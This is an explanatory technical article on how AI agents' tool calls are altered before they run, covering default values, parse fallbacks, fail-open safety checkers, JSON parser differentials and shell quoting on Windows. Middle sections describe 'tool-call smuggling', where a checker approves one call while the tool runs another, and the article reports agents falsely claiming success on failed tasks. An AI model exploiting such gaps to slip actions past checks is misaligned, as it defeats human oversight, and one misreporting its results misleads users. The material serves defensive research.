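Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected tool schemas from MCP servers. About 11% of the tools declared a default, and 60% of the servers had at least one such tool. For each of 4,693 distinct schemas, they took a call that omitted the fields with defaults and compared its arguments with and without the defaults filled in. They also ran the call through validators for two versions of JSON Schema. The arguments or the validation verdict differed in 558 cases (11.9%). In 17 of these, the validators gave different results on whether the schema itself was valid.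 The other 541 differed because of defaults.

In the 541 schemas, a default could conflict with the one used by the function behind the tool. Filling in a default always changes the arguments, so the test mostly counts schemas that have one. If the two defaults match, the call does the same thing whether or not the default is filled in. The survey didn't run the tools, so the share with conflicting defaults is unknown, and the result doesn't show that one tool in eight misbehaves.

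### Fallbacks after a failed parse

Software may also need a value when the model answered but the harness couldn't parse the answer. Many programs then use a fallback, which is a value or action fixed in advance that works like a default for the whole reply.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. The models chose "GREEN" to cooperate or "BROWN" to defect. If a reply still failed after ten tries, the program recorded "GREEN", which the paper calls a safe default. This keeps the simulation running, but it also counts failed replies as cooperation, which is what the study measures.

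The researchers saw no parsing failures in llama4:16x17b, the model behind their main results, so the fallback probably didn't affect those results. But it could raise the measured cooperation of a model that did have failures. If a model cooperates at rate *c* and a fraction *f* of its choices fall back to "GREEN", which counts as cooperation, the measured rate is (1 − *f*)*c* + *f*. On one network, llama4:16x17b cooperated 29.1% of the time and people 36.8%. A model with the same behavior and an 11% failure rate would have matched the human average almost exactly, only because of the fallback. This calculation ignores the effect on other players, who react to what their neighbors did. The paper also compares eight other models but doesn't report their failure rates.

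The best source for a measured effect is *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026). It examined the graders, the programs that score models' replies, of eight published benchmarks with multiple-choice questions about images. When a grader can't find an answer in the reply, it may pick the option with the most similar spelling, pick one at random, assume "yes", or mark the reply wrong. On MMAD, a benchmark about industrial inspection, a model asked whether a part was defective replied, "The object is a nail." The grader matched this to "Yes" and marked it correct.

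Hasan and Lwowski ran five small open models on MMAD and scored the same stored replies under different rules. Pixtral-12B got 65.6% with the closest-spelling rule and 44.4% when unreadable replies counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B fell from 74.1% to 52.2% under the same change. The other three models always gave a clear option letter, and their scores didn't change. Counting unreadable replies as wrong also causes errors, because some of those replies stated the right answer in words. In a sample of 110 replies without a clear letter, the model had committed to an answer in only 23%, but the closest-spelling rule marked 72% of them correct.

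A fallback can't change an accuracy score by more than the share of replies it applies to, which was 29% for Pixtral and 37% for Llama. When that share is tiny, the choice of fallback hardly matters. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a simulation in which agents settle on a shared name, and tested two ways of handling an unreadable reply. One version asked again before choosing at random, and the other chose at random immediately. In both, 7 of 20 runs settled on the same letter. Under 1% of calls failed to parse, so a large effect was unlikely, and twenty runs are too few to detect a small one.

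A low average failure rate can hide a trial with many failures. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) studies groups of models that revise their estimates over several turns. If a model's reply stays unreadable, the program falls back on the model's previous estimate, so the model appears to have kept its estimate on purpose. In one task, the average fallback rate was at most 3.2% in any condition, but the rate in one trial was 38%. The study's main classifications for that task stayed the same when the fallback turns were included.

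Researchers can deal with this with little effort by reporting how often the fallback ran and what the result would be under another rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does so for AI judges that may change their verdict when a policy is reworded. One judge returned malformed JSON in 153 of 735 comparisons. The paper gives that judge's rate of changed verdicts as a range, from the rate with these comparisons left out to the rate with all of them counted as changed. Few simulation papers report this much. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 and found that details of how the prompts were built and the replies parsed were missing in 77% of cases.

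### Failing open and failing closed

The choice of fallback matters most in a safety check. Suppose a harness uses a second model to check whether a tool call is allowed, and can't parse the reply. The harness then runs the call if the check fails open and blocks it if the check fails closed.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model. In 30 of the systems, it found code that should have rejected an invalid reply but instead used a default or passed the failure on as a normal result. Google's Gemini CLI has an optional checker that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The checker allows the call if the reply is empty or doesn't parse, or if the request fails. Two later safeguards would block the call if the checker raised an error, but they are never triggered because the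 checker returns an approval instead.

The research agent STORM uses a model to check whether a topic is appropriate, and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". Any other reply counts as approval, including a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer.

Most of these faults probably do little damage. Weng and colleagues found 146 of them and judged that 23 were in places where a bad reply could cause harm. Adding the missing check would have obstructed the attack in only one of the 23, and only partly. But their screening left out faults that occur only when users turn on a setting, such as the one in Gemini CLI's security checker, even though users who turn on that checker are relying on it.

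Other systems deliberately fail closed. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential data to coding agents. The filter blocks a prompt if the checking model takes more than ten seconds, returns invalid JSON, or gives an unknown verdict. The reason is that a leak can't be undone, while a needless block only annoys the programmer. If *p* is the chance that an unchecked prompt is harmful, *H* the harm from allowing a harmful one, and *B* the harm from blocking a harmless one, blocking is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*. If a leak is 999 times as bad as a needless block, blocking is better whenever more than one unchecked prompt in 1,000 is harmful. An attacker can also raise *p* by writing text that makes the checker fail.

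*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It uses short pieces of ordinary code to check tool calls against rules, such as whether a customer may cancel. If a check crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call run, so that a bug in the check doesn't block legitimate work. This is easier to defend than Gemini CLI's behavior, because the checks don't rely on a model whose reply might be unreadable, and the error is recorded. It would still be a poor rule for a check on deletions.

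Refusing to act isn't always safe either. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) rejects a robot's action if a field is missing or a check fails, but it exempts a few emergency actions, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous grip. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), agents plan how to restore electricity after a failure, and doing nothing leaves people without power. If a model fails to write a usable plan, the program builds plans from a list of candidate actions. If the model that chooses between plans fails, the program picks one using a formula that rewards restored supply and penalizes overloaded lines. The plan must still pass the same physical checks as any other. This is a much better fallback than a fixed answer, but few agents work on problems where a formula can rank the options.

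### Choosing and showing defaults

Without defaults, an agent would have to specify every timeout and sort order. It would write longer calls and make more mistakes, often about things the tool's author knows better. Defaults also let an author add an option without breaking older calls. And if a field is required, a model that lacks the information may make up a value. So it makes sense to keep defaults for routine settings and remove them where the choice has serious consequences.

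For `delete_records`, the smallest improvement is to make `dry_run` default to true everywhere. The result then has to state clearly that the tool deleted nothing, or the agent may report a cleanup that never happened. Making the field required is better, because omitting it then causes an error and the model has to choose. tianpan.co goes further and recommends removing such a field from the model's control, so that the developer's code determines whether a run is real. For example, the harness could always count the records to be deleted first, and delete them only after a person has approved the number. This suits an agent that reads untrusted web pages, because text on a page can't make the model change a setting it doesn't control.

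A default that is cautious for one tool can mislead in another. A `limit` of 20 makes a deletion less harmful, but in an example from tianpan.co, an agent lists support tickets with that same default. When a user asks whether any are urgent, the agent answers from the first 20 and may miss the urgent ones. A higher default still leaves out tickets when there are more than the limit. The tool should include a count such as "20 of 3,112 tickets" in its result, to show the model that the list is incomplete.

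Conflicts between layers are easier to fix. A developer can generate the schema from the function's signature, so that both have the same default, and have the harness fill in missing fields once, before the permission check. A person asked to approve the deletion would then see `"dry_run": false`, which the model's own call omits. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz included the step of filling in missing fields in a defense they tested on 1,120 ordinary calls. The defense completed the 200 calls with a missing default and blocked none.

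The harness should also log the complete arguments separately from the emitted call, as tianpan.co recommends, and it can return them to the model with the result:

```json
{
  "deleted": 412,
  "ran_with": {"table": "sessions", "older_than_days": 90,
               "dry_run": false, "limit": null}
}
```

For a search, this lets the model detect a narrow default and try again. For a deletion, it comes too late to save the rows, but the agent can tell the user what happened while a backup may still exist.

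## What happens when two programs read the same call differently?

If the model omits a field, two layers with different defaults can give it different values. Two programs can also disagree about a value the model did write, even if the call is complete and neither program repairs it. When two programs read the same bytes as different data, security researchers call it a *parser differential*.

In an agent, one program often checks a call and another runs it. If they parse the call differently, the call that runs is not the one that was checked.

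### A call with two ages

Suppose a company's checking program refuses any `delete_records` call with an age below 90 days. It receives these arguments:

```json
{"table": "sessions", "older_than_days": 365, "older_than_days": 30}
```

This is valid JSON. Some parsers keep the first copy of a repeated name and others keep the last, so the result depends on which parsers the checker and the tool use:

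| Checker keeps | Tool keeps | Checker's decision | What the tool does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First copy | First copy | Approves 365 | Deletes sessions older than 365 days |
| First copy | Last copy | Approves 365 | Deletes sessions older than 30 days |
| Last copy | Either | Refuses 30 | Nothing |

In the second row, the tool deletes sessions that the company's rule was meant to protect, and no program reports an error. Both parsers behave as documented, so a developer who tested either program alone would find nothing wrong. A schema check wouldn't help, because validators normally work on the parsed object, which by then contains only one age, and 365 and 30 are both integers.

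The correct reading of the call is also unclear. The model might have output 30 to correct the first number, or something between the model and the tool might have added it.

### Why JSON allows repeated names

According to Bray, whose standard defines JSON, the names in an object "SHOULD be unique". In internet standards, a capitalized "should" is a strong recommendation, weaker than the requirement "must". Bray describes the behavior of software that receives repeated names as "unpredictable". Many parsers return only the last name/value pair, some report an error, and some return every pair.

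In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith trace the problem to the JSON standard, which permits repeated names, gives no rule for choosing between them, and requires parsers to accept all valid JSON. Read literally, that last requirement forbids parsers from rejecting repeated names, even though rejecting them would be safest. Bray, however, mentions parsers that reject them and does not object.

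The security company Bishop Fox suspects that the JSON standard recommends unique names rather than requiring them to avoid breaking parsers that were already in use. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines a stricter form of JSON whose objects "MUST NOT have members with duplicate names", but developers have to choose to use it. In October 2025, someone reported that even recommending unique names contradicts JSON's companion standard, which doesn't ask for them. *RFC Errata* (RFC Editor, 2025) lists the report as rejected the next day.

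A parser may keep the first or last copy of a repeated item simply because of how it stores data. Ali and Smith give an example from Android, whose app packages could contain two files with the same name. One Android program for reading packages, written in Java, used a table in which a later entry replaced an earlier one. Another, written in C, used a table that returned the earlier entry. One program could therefore verify a harmless file while the other installed a different one. Ali and Smith found the same pattern in web addresses that repeat a parameter and in emails with several "From" lines.

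### From web servers to shopping carts

Researchers described a related problem, HTTP request smuggling, in 2005. Many websites have a front server that checks requests and passes them to a second server. If the two servers split the same data into requests differently, the second can process a request that the front server never checked.

In 2017, a JSON version of this problem affected the database CouchDB, which had one JSON parser written in Erlang and another in JavaScript. According to Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), if a new user's record listed the user's roles twice, CouchDB checked the second list when deciding whether to save the record, then used the first to decide what the user could do. Ordinary users could therefore make themselves administrators. The developers fixed this by making the Erlang parser keep the last copy of a repeated field, as the JavaScript parser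 did, but CouchDB still accepted records with repeated fields.

Bishop Fox's *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities* (2021) surveyed 49 JSON parsers and used small test systems to show the consequences of their differences. In one, a shop's cart service checks each order and forwards the original text to a payment service. An order gives one item's quantity twice, first as −1 and then as 1. The cart service reads the last copy, 1, and approves an order worth $700. The payment service reads the first copy, −1, so it subtracts the item's $200 price from the $500 for the other goods and charges $300.

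The cart's developer had a sensible reason to forward the original text, because writing the order out again would take extra work. Doing so doesn't always help, either. Bishop Fox found that the C++ library rapidjson writes repeated names back out. With the Java library JSON-iterator, reading a field returned the first copy, but the written output contained the last, so a single program can check one value and pass on another.

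### How often parsers disagree

By Trail of Bits' count, seven of the 49 parsers in Bishop Fox's survey take the first copy of a repeated name. Of the 1,176 possible pairs of parsers, 294 (7 × 42), or a quarter, combine one of these seven with a parser that doesn't. The share in real systems is probably lower, because none of the seven is the most common parser in its language.

Repeated names are only one cause of disagreement. Möller, Weißberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers*, searched for others automatically. They gave 22 popular parsers in five programming languages the same valid JSON, had each one write out what it had read, and compared the results. Two outputs could look different and still mean the same thing, such as when one parser writes a letter as a numeric code. The researchers needed a parser to put the outputs into a common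 form, but any parser might be faulty, so they had three parsers vote on whether each difference was real.

After 24 hours, the test had found 29,266 inputs that at least two parsers read differently. One difference in how parsers handle numbers can account for thousands of these inputs, so the total is not a count of separate faults. Parsers were fully compatible within only two groups: eight parsers written in C, C++ and Java, and the two from the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Parsers in the same language were no more likely to agree than parsers in different ones, so a team can't avoid the problem by writing everything in one language.

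By default, Google's Java library Gson drops `null` fields when it writes JSON. This documented difference would matter for `delete_records` because a `null` that strict validation would have rejected becomes an absent field, which the next program may fill with a default.

In a 2026 project at Aalto University in Finland, *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, Kivalo and Ginzboorg applied the same general method to more software. They tested 41 parsers in ten languages and two database engines, and found exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of the pairs. Unlike Möller and colleagues, they included malformed JSON, which gives parsers more ways to differ. Their poster doesn't define "exploitable", so the percentage is better evidence that parsers differ than that systems are vulnerable. They also audited about 20 open-source projects and found three ways to get past a check on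 input. One was in HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, whose functions for reading JSON often returned different values than the servers behind it did.

Trail of Bits considers Go's handling of capital letters worse than its handling of repeated names. When Go's standard parser fills in a program's declared fields, it ignores case and keeps the last match, even if an earlier name matched exactly. Almost no other parser does this, so a Go program can read the same call differently from nearly any program it works with. Trail of Bits reports that such differences allowed it to find ways around login checks in its clients' systems. Go's newer JSON library rejects repeated names and matches case exactly by default.

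### Two fixes in the Go SDK

Go's unusual rule reached agents through MCP's official Go SDK. GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) reports that the SDK accepted messages whose field names had the wrong capitalization, which a program checking for exact field names could miss. MCP's TypeScript and Python SDKs would reject the same messages. In February 2026 the maintainers switched the Go SDK to a case-sensitive parser.

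The replacement also had a fault. It treated a name ending in an invisible character as the same name without it, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Improper handling of null Unicode character* (2026), published three weeks after the earlier notice. If a message contained both names, the replacement used the last one. The maintainers fixed this too. Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported both faults, and neither notice mentions any actual misuse.

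In May, GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) described a similar fault in Envoy AI Gateway, a program that relays messages between agents and tools. The gateway could choose a wrongly capitalized field over the correct one and then write a new message with normal names. A checker that ran before the gateway could therefore approve a request for one tool while the tool server received a request for another. The new message was well-formed, so it showed no sign that the original had been ambiguous. The notice rates the fault as low severity, and version 0.6.0 fixes it.

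### How the parsers in an agent compare

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave 11 deployed parsers the same 22 tool calls, each with a repeated name or a disguised copy of one, such as a copy with different capitals. Of the 55 pairs of parsers, 43 disagreed about the value of the targeted field in at least one call. No pair disagreed about the ordinary calls used as a control.

Six of the parsers keep every name as written, three are Go parsers that fill in declared fields, and two belong to official MCP kits. Every pair of parsers from different groups disagreed about unusual capitals, which accounts for 36 of the 43 pairs (6 × 3 + 6 × 2 + 3 × 2). Another five pairs disagreed because one parser kept the first copy of a repeated name. The last two involve the faulty version of the parser that the Go SDK had adopted as a replacement.

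The parser that kept the first copy was Python's standard one with a custom setting. By default it keeps the last copy, like the others in the test. Most of these parsers would therefore agree on 30 for the call with two ages, and the result in the dangerous row of the table would occur only with a less common parser or setting. Capital letters are a more realistic source of trouble because parsers can disagree about them under default settings.

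A single program can also parse the same call in two ways. When a call repeated an argument, vLLM's parser for calls that look like Python code kept the last value if it read the whole reply at once. If the reply arrived in pieces, the parser combined the two values into one that appeared nowhere in the call.

The same study tested whether models write such calls. Ten models read a document that asked them to copy values exactly and let later values win, which invites a repeated name. None of them wrote one into the call itself. But for seven of the models, the researchers received an object that a server had already parsed or rewritten, so a repeated name could have disappeared on the way. For the other three, they could inspect the raw text in 195 trials. Finding no cases there is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and because those trials used prompts designed to cause the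 problem, the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

Some tools accept a whole JSON document, such as a settings file, as a string argument and parse it themselves. When the researchers asked models to copy a settings object with a repeated name into such a string, the models kept the repetition in 81 of 86 calls. A faithful copy should keep it, but the tool's parser then determines which value is used.

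Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz focus mainly on deliberate misuse, which they call tool-call smuggling, in which an attacker gets a checker to approve one call while the tool runs another.

### Why validation fails and a shared parse works

The study compared several defenses on 7,412 crafted calls. With no defense, 361 of the calls ran the attacker's action when the checker kept the first copy and the tool kept the last. Strict validation stopped only nine of them, because the validator checked the values the checker had read, which fit the schema, and the tool then parsed the original text again.

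Forbidding extra fields in the schema would catch some disguised names, as long as the validator matches names exactly. It can't catch an exact repeat, because parsing leaves only one field with that name.

Parsing the call once in the checker and then forwarding the original text stopped none of the 361. The shopping cart had the same flaw. A provider's strict mode controls only what the model generates, so it can't prevent changes that another program makes later.

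Another defense is to parse each call with two different parsers and refuse it if the results differ. For the call with two ages, a parser that keeps the first copy returns 365 and one that keeps the last returns 30, so the checker refuses the call. But this works only if one of the two parsers reads calls the same way the tool does. In the study, a pair of Python settings caught exact repeats but missed the invisible character, because both settings treated the name containing it as a separate name. A company would have to know which parser each tool uses and keep track of every update.

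The defense that worked parses the call once and gives the same parsed object to the checker and the tool. It also removes any field that the approved schema doesn't list and fills in the defaults. If the shared parser keeps the last copy, both programs receive this:

```json
{"table": "sessions", "older_than_days": 30, "dry_run": false}
```

The checker refuses the call because 30 is below 90. If the shared parser keeps the first copy, the checker approves 365 and the tool deletes only sessions older than 365 days. The company's rule holds in both cases. None of the 7,412 crafted calls got past this defense on any of the six combinations of checker and tool the researchers tried.

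When the tool runs in a different process or on another machine, it can't receive the same object, so the checker has to send text that the tool parses again. In the study's design, the checker writes the approved call in a fixed form, with each name once and no unnecessary character escapes. It then adds a seal, a code computed from the call and its identifier with a secret key it shares with the tool. The tool verifies the seal before parsing the text. Without the seal, another program could change the text after the check. When repeated names were added at that point with no seal in place, they took effect on five of the six tools tested.

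### What a shared parse doesn't fix

If the checker and the tool share a parse, they will agree on the value, but it may not be the intended one. In the call with two ages, the parser still has to choose between 365 and 30. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also recommend refusing calls with repeated names or with names that differ only in capitalization. This goes against the robustness principle, but it does little harm if models almost never write such calls, and the model can respond to the error by resending the call with one number.

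Removing unlisted fields can cause harm even without an attacker. It would still turn the dry run with the misspelled `dryrun` field into a real deletion, and both the checker and the tool would read the call that way. Refusing the call would be better here. When the researchers tested a schema that forbids extra fields, the checker refused every call that carried a field added by a malicious tool server, so this stricter rule need not weaken the defense. But an agent that uses it would have to handle more errors, because harmless extra fields would also stop a call.

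The study's design also doesn't check types or handle schemas that offer alternatives, such as a field that can be either a number or a list. It parses JSON inside a string only if the schema marks the string as JSON. No schema the researchers saw does this, so an operator would have to add the marks by hand. The seal doesn't protect against someone who has the key. A valid sealed call could also be sent again within its time limit, unless the tool keeps a record of the calls it has already run.

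The score of zero out of 7,412 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 361 of those calls, about 5%, caused harm without any defense in the combination described above. The same researchers designed both the attacks and the defense, so outside testing could still find a gap. But the approach should hold up better than the alternatives, because it removes the second interpretation and doesn't depend on a list of known tricks.

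The practical danger is harder to judge. The study's attacks ran on test data, and several assume that the attacker already controls a program that relays the calls. Such an attacker could rewrite a call openly, but a good checker would refuse it, so the attacker still benefits when the two programs read the call differently. The researchers also reported three deployed products in which the check and the action treated capital letters differently, which suggests that the mismatch these attacks need exists outside the laboratory.

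### When the log records the wrong call

Suppose the checker in the example logs each decision. It records the call with two ages as an approved deletion of sessions older than 365 days. A week later, a customer asks why a session from two months ago is missing. An investigator who trusts the log will rule out the agent and look for a faulty backup, another cleanup job or a wrong clock.

The log entry accurately records what the checker approved, but the investigator needs to know what the tool ran. In all three attacks that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz ran from start to finish, the log named only the approved call. A detailed log can make this worse, because an investigator who sees a complete set of plausible arguments has less reason to look further.

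They recommend recording the approved arguments alongside those the tool receives. A program could then compare the two and raise an alarm when they differ. That wouldn't save the sessions, but it would show investigators where to look on the first day.

The original text is also worth keeping as plain text. If a log system stores the call as JSON data, its parser may keep only one of the two ages, and the log will no longer show that there were two. The log should also include the version of each parser. In early 2026, the MCP Go SDK twice changed how it read unusual names, so an investigator who replays an old message through the current version may get a different call from the one that ran.

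A person who approves calls depends on the same kind of record. The approval prompt shows the call as one program read it, and if a different program runs the tool, the person may approve 365 and get 30. Showing the raw text wouldn't help much, because a repeated name is easy to overlook in a long call. People can also misread a prompt that is technically correct. Ali and Smith describe a malicious PDF with an attached file whose name began "has been verified". When the PDF reader asked whether to open the file, the name looked like part of the program's own message.

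## Can a correctly parsed command still change before it runs?

Parsing a call only once means the checker and the tool use the same arguments. But for many agents, the most important argument is a shell command, which is a small program in its own language. JSON represents the command as plain text, so other software has to parse it later and can change it even if every earlier step worked correctly.

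A shell is a program that reads text commands and starts other programs. Bash is the usual one on Linux. Windows has PowerShell and the older cmd.exe, and many Windows developers also use Git Bash, which comes with the version-control program Git.

The five handovers that Yang and colleagues count on the way to the program are these:

1. The harness turns the call's arguments into text.
2. A wrapper adds the harness's own instructions around the command and starts a shell.
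3. The shell splits the command into a program name and arguments.
4. The operating system passes the arguments to the program.
5. The program interprets them.

### A commit message that loses its quotes

Suppose an agent on Windows wants to record a change in Git with the message `Rename "id" to "key"`. It writes this command for PowerShell:

```
git commit -m 'Rename "id" to "key"'
```

The command is correct, because the single quotes make everything between them one argument. But on Windows, as Microsoft explains, each program parses its own command line. PowerShell therefore has to join the arguments into a single string, which Git splits again. Windows PowerShell 5.1 puts double quotes around an argument with spaces, but doesn't mark the double quotes already inside it:

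```
git commit -m "Rename "id" to "key""
```

Git treats every double quote as the start or end of a quoted string and discards the quote mark. It records the message as `Rename id to key` and reports success.

With the message `Rename "user id" to "key"`, the space between `user` and `id` falls outside the quotes. Git then receives the message `Rename user` and a separate argument, `id to key`, which it treats as a file name. The agent gets an error about a missing file it never mentioned.

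According to Microsoft's *about_Parsing*, PowerShell 7.3 began to preserve quotes inside arguments, but it still uses the old method for cmd.exe and batch files. Other characters cause trouble elsewhere:

| In the command | Where it changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An empty argument | PowerShell 5.1 | The argument disappears |
| Two backslashes in a row | Git Bash on Windows | One backslash remains |
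| More than about 8,000 characters | Git Bash on Windows | The rest is missing |
| A line break | cmd.exe | The command ends there |
| `%PATH%` | A batch file | The variable's value replaces the name |
| `!x` in double quotes | Bash in an interactive terminal | Bash looks for an earlier command starting with x |

Ordinary software can also change a command before running it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24739* (2026) describes a flaw in Symfony, a set of PHP components, that could pass corrupted or shortened arguments to a program started from Git Bash. According to the notice, this could lead to destructive file operations.

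### Observing a command without running it

Yang and colleagues use the term *intent-execution correspondence* to mean that a tool executes the action that the emitted call specifies under the tool's description. A silent change breaks this correspondence without producing an error. For a shell command, the action includes the program, its arguments in order, the working directory and any input.

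To check whether a handover changed a command, the researchers run the text from before and after it through the receiving program's parser and compare the results. Comparing the text directly would give false alarms, because different texts can specify the same action. In Bash, for example, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` are the same word. When the researchers tried direct comparison on 35 pairs of equivalent texts, it marked 15 as changed.

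They also needed to test recorded commands without running them, since a command might delete files. They start the shell exactly as the harness does, but replace the program that would execute the command with one that records what it receives. Bash, for example, can read a file of instructions before it runs a command, so they put the recorder in that file. To see what reaches a program such as Git, they substitute a small program that lists the arguments it receives. They attribute the change to the first handover at which the parsed action differs.

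The researchers checked the method by introducing known faults in 168 tests. In 30 of them, the fault changed what the program received. The method correctly identified the handover where the change occurred in all 30, and reported no change in the other 138.

### How often commands changed on Windows

The main data are 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made for six developers at one company over 11 weeks. All ran on Windows, through Git Bash or PowerShell 5.1. Yang and colleagues selected 11,982 calls with risky content, such as paired backslashes, double quotes inside an argument, or at least 1,000 characters of text. Of these, 1,199 changed before they ran, which is 10.0% of the selected calls and 2.5% of all calls.

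Through Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0% of the risky calls changed. The rate was 67.0% for calls with a pair of backslashes and 100% for calls of at least 8,000 characters. In PowerShell, 6.6% changed, and about two thirds of those lost a double quote.

The merged backslashes are the most worrying result. Suppose an agent runs this command to save the path `C:\new` in a file:

```
printf 'C:\\new' > path.txt
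```

If the two backslashes become one, `printf` reads `\n` as a line break. The file then contains `C:` on one line and `ew` on the next, with no error. Before the researchers installed their repair, 663 calls with merged backslashes ran in the sessions, and 535 of them (80.7%) did the wrong thing without reporting an error. Commands that Git Bash cut short were easier to notice, because all 11 in this part of the study failed with an error.

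The 10.0% figure is probably too low for these sessions. The researchers replayed each call with the shortest wrapper that the harness generates, but another 231 calls had failed in the original sessions because their wrappers were longer. Including them raises the proportion that changed to 3.0% of all calls.

But these sessions may not be typical of Windows users. In sessions from two outside developers, only 7 of 657 risky Windows calls changed, or about 1%. The study also didn't measure how much harm the changes did. Some of the 535 wrong actions may have been as minor as a missing backslash in a printed message.

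Anthropic has since fixed part of the problem in Claude Code 2.1.335, released in early December, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). On the Pro and Max plans, long commands that used to be cut short before they reached Git Bash now arrive whole, or Claude Code refuses them with a message. The entry doesn't mention merged backslashes, which caused most of the silent changes.

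### Why Linux is different

Most of the changes to commands happened on Windows. On Linux, a command that the harness passed to its shell as an argument arrived intact every time. Yang and colleagues checked 1,779 calls through four harnesses, 4,012 calls by nine developers, and 161,214 Codex calls from the outside developers.

Part of this difference comes from the operating system. Schindelin's *Merge branch 'fix-msys2-quoting-bugs'*, a set of fixes for Git, notes that Linux and macOS accept a command line already split into arguments. The arguments don't have to be joined into a string and split again, so the commit message would keep its quotes.

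A harness can still cause a command to change on Linux if it processes the command before Bash parses it. Terminus-2, an agent on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, types its commands into an interactive terminal as a person would. A tab triggers automatic completion, and an exclamation mark can make Bash look up an earlier command. In 4,434 public runs of Terminus-2 and a related agent, 245 batches of keystrokes contained one of these hazards, and 186 of those batches changed. The changes affected 137 of the 4,356 scored runs, or about 3%, which could matter on a leaderboard where the top agents have similar scores.

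Aider prompts the model for Bash commands but passes them to the system's default shell, which on some Linux systems is the simpler dash. Some valid Bash commands fail in dash.

### The model gets the blame

When a changed command fails, the error message refers to the text the model wrote. A reader of the transcript sees a command followed by a syntax error and will probably conclude that the model wrote it badly. In the Windows sessions, 426 calls failed with a Bash or Python parse error. By the researchers' method, 306 of them were valid when the model wrote them but changed before they ran.

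Yang and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could identify the failures caused by the path. Two people labeled a sample of failures with visible errors and agreed on the labels for 102. The path had caused 56 of these. When the judge read the whole transcript at once, it attributed 97 of the 102 to the model and none to the path. When run in two other ways, it attributed more failures to the path but was hardly more accurate. In one of these, it identified 29 of the 56 path failures but also attributed 20 of the 46 other failures to the path. The researchers' own method identified 54 of the 56, with one false alarm.

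The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly old open model. A current model might be more likely to flag PowerShell as a possible problem, but it couldn't confirm this from the transcript, which doesn't contain the text that the shell or program received.

An agent trying to recover lacks the same information. It recovered from 162 of the 306 path failures by retrying, gave up on 30 after retries, and didn't retry the other 114. Each successful recovery used 3.9 times as many tokens as a single clean request.

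In a separate test, 13 models from several vendors were each asked three times to make a Git commit with quotes in the message. All of them wrote a correct command, but only 1 of the 39 runs recorded the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent still reported success. The test harness appended the command to a PowerShell command line, as Aider does on Windows, and this method changes quotes at two points. The result shows what can happen when a harness launches commands badly, not how often it happens in Claude Code or Codex.

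Agents also often reported success falsely on the researchers' benchmark, IEC-Bench, describing 665 of 949 failed runs as complete. These runs used four older models on tasks designed to trigger changes, and some failed because of the model's own mistakes. The figure is therefore better evidence of how poorly those agents checked their work than of how often the path misled them.

### Delivering the command by another route

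Adding more quotes or backslashes is not a reliable repair, because each layer removes some of them and the right number depends on how many layers follow. In tests by Yang and colleagues, putting fresh quotes around every argument corrected only 3 of the 30 faults that had changed a command.

The repair tool, INTACT, avoids the parser that causes the change. For Claude Code on Windows, it saves the command in a file that the same shell then reads. Git Bash never handles the command as a long quoted argument, so it can't merge the backslashes or cut the text. For PowerShell, INTACT can encode the whole command in letters and digits that the wrapper passes on unchanged. If PowerShell 5.1 must still build a command line for a program, INTACT writes the quotes according to that program's rules. For example, it sends the commit message as `Rename \"id\" to \"key\"`, and Git restores the original.

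INTACT refuses to run a command that it can't deliver intact. For example, it refuses a command containing several lines of text under cmd.exe, which stops at the first line break, because running the first line alone could do something quite different from the full command. The model receives a message explaining what didn't run and why, so it can write the command another way.

The researchers measured the effect with pairs of tasks that differ in one piece of text, which causes a command to change in only one of the two. They took 173 pairs in which the agent had passed the harmless version and failed the other after a command changed, then replayed its recorded actions with INTACT repairing the path. The repair turned 137 of the 173 failures (79.2%) into passes. It fixed none of 187 failures in which no command had changed, which is good evidence that it works by fixing the path.

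Most of the 36 remaining failures had another cause. In 22, an action failed even though nothing had changed it. In 12, the agent had already given up after a misleading error, so its recorded actions didn't contain a complete solution. The last two involved PowerShell features that INTACT doesn't handle.

One change can also hide another. Of the 137 rescued failures, 69 came from the launch that changes quotes twice. Repairing only the second change fixed none of them, because the first had already altered the command. Repairing only the first fixed 31, and repairing both fixed all 69. A developer who fixes one quoting bug and still sees failures could easily blame the model for the rest.

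INTACT also ran in some of the company's real sessions. It rerouted 3,577 commands, including 227 that would otherwise have changed, and added about 4 milliseconds to each. The same team designed the measurement, the benchmark and the repair, so a test by another group would be valuable.

Moving a command into a file can interfere with security checks, because a rule that blocks certain commands may then be applied only to an instruction to read the file. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the permission rules to the original command. Claude Code's December update includes a setting for a similar conflict. According to Releasebot, it lets administrators keep each Bash command in one argument for tools that match command lines, but long commands may then fail.

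### What QuoteBench shows about comparing models

Changes to a command before it reaches the program can also distort comparisons between models. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 56 tasks that each require a single Bash command. A typical task is to create a file containing an exact text full of quotes, backslashes and dollar signs. The test checks only the resulting files.

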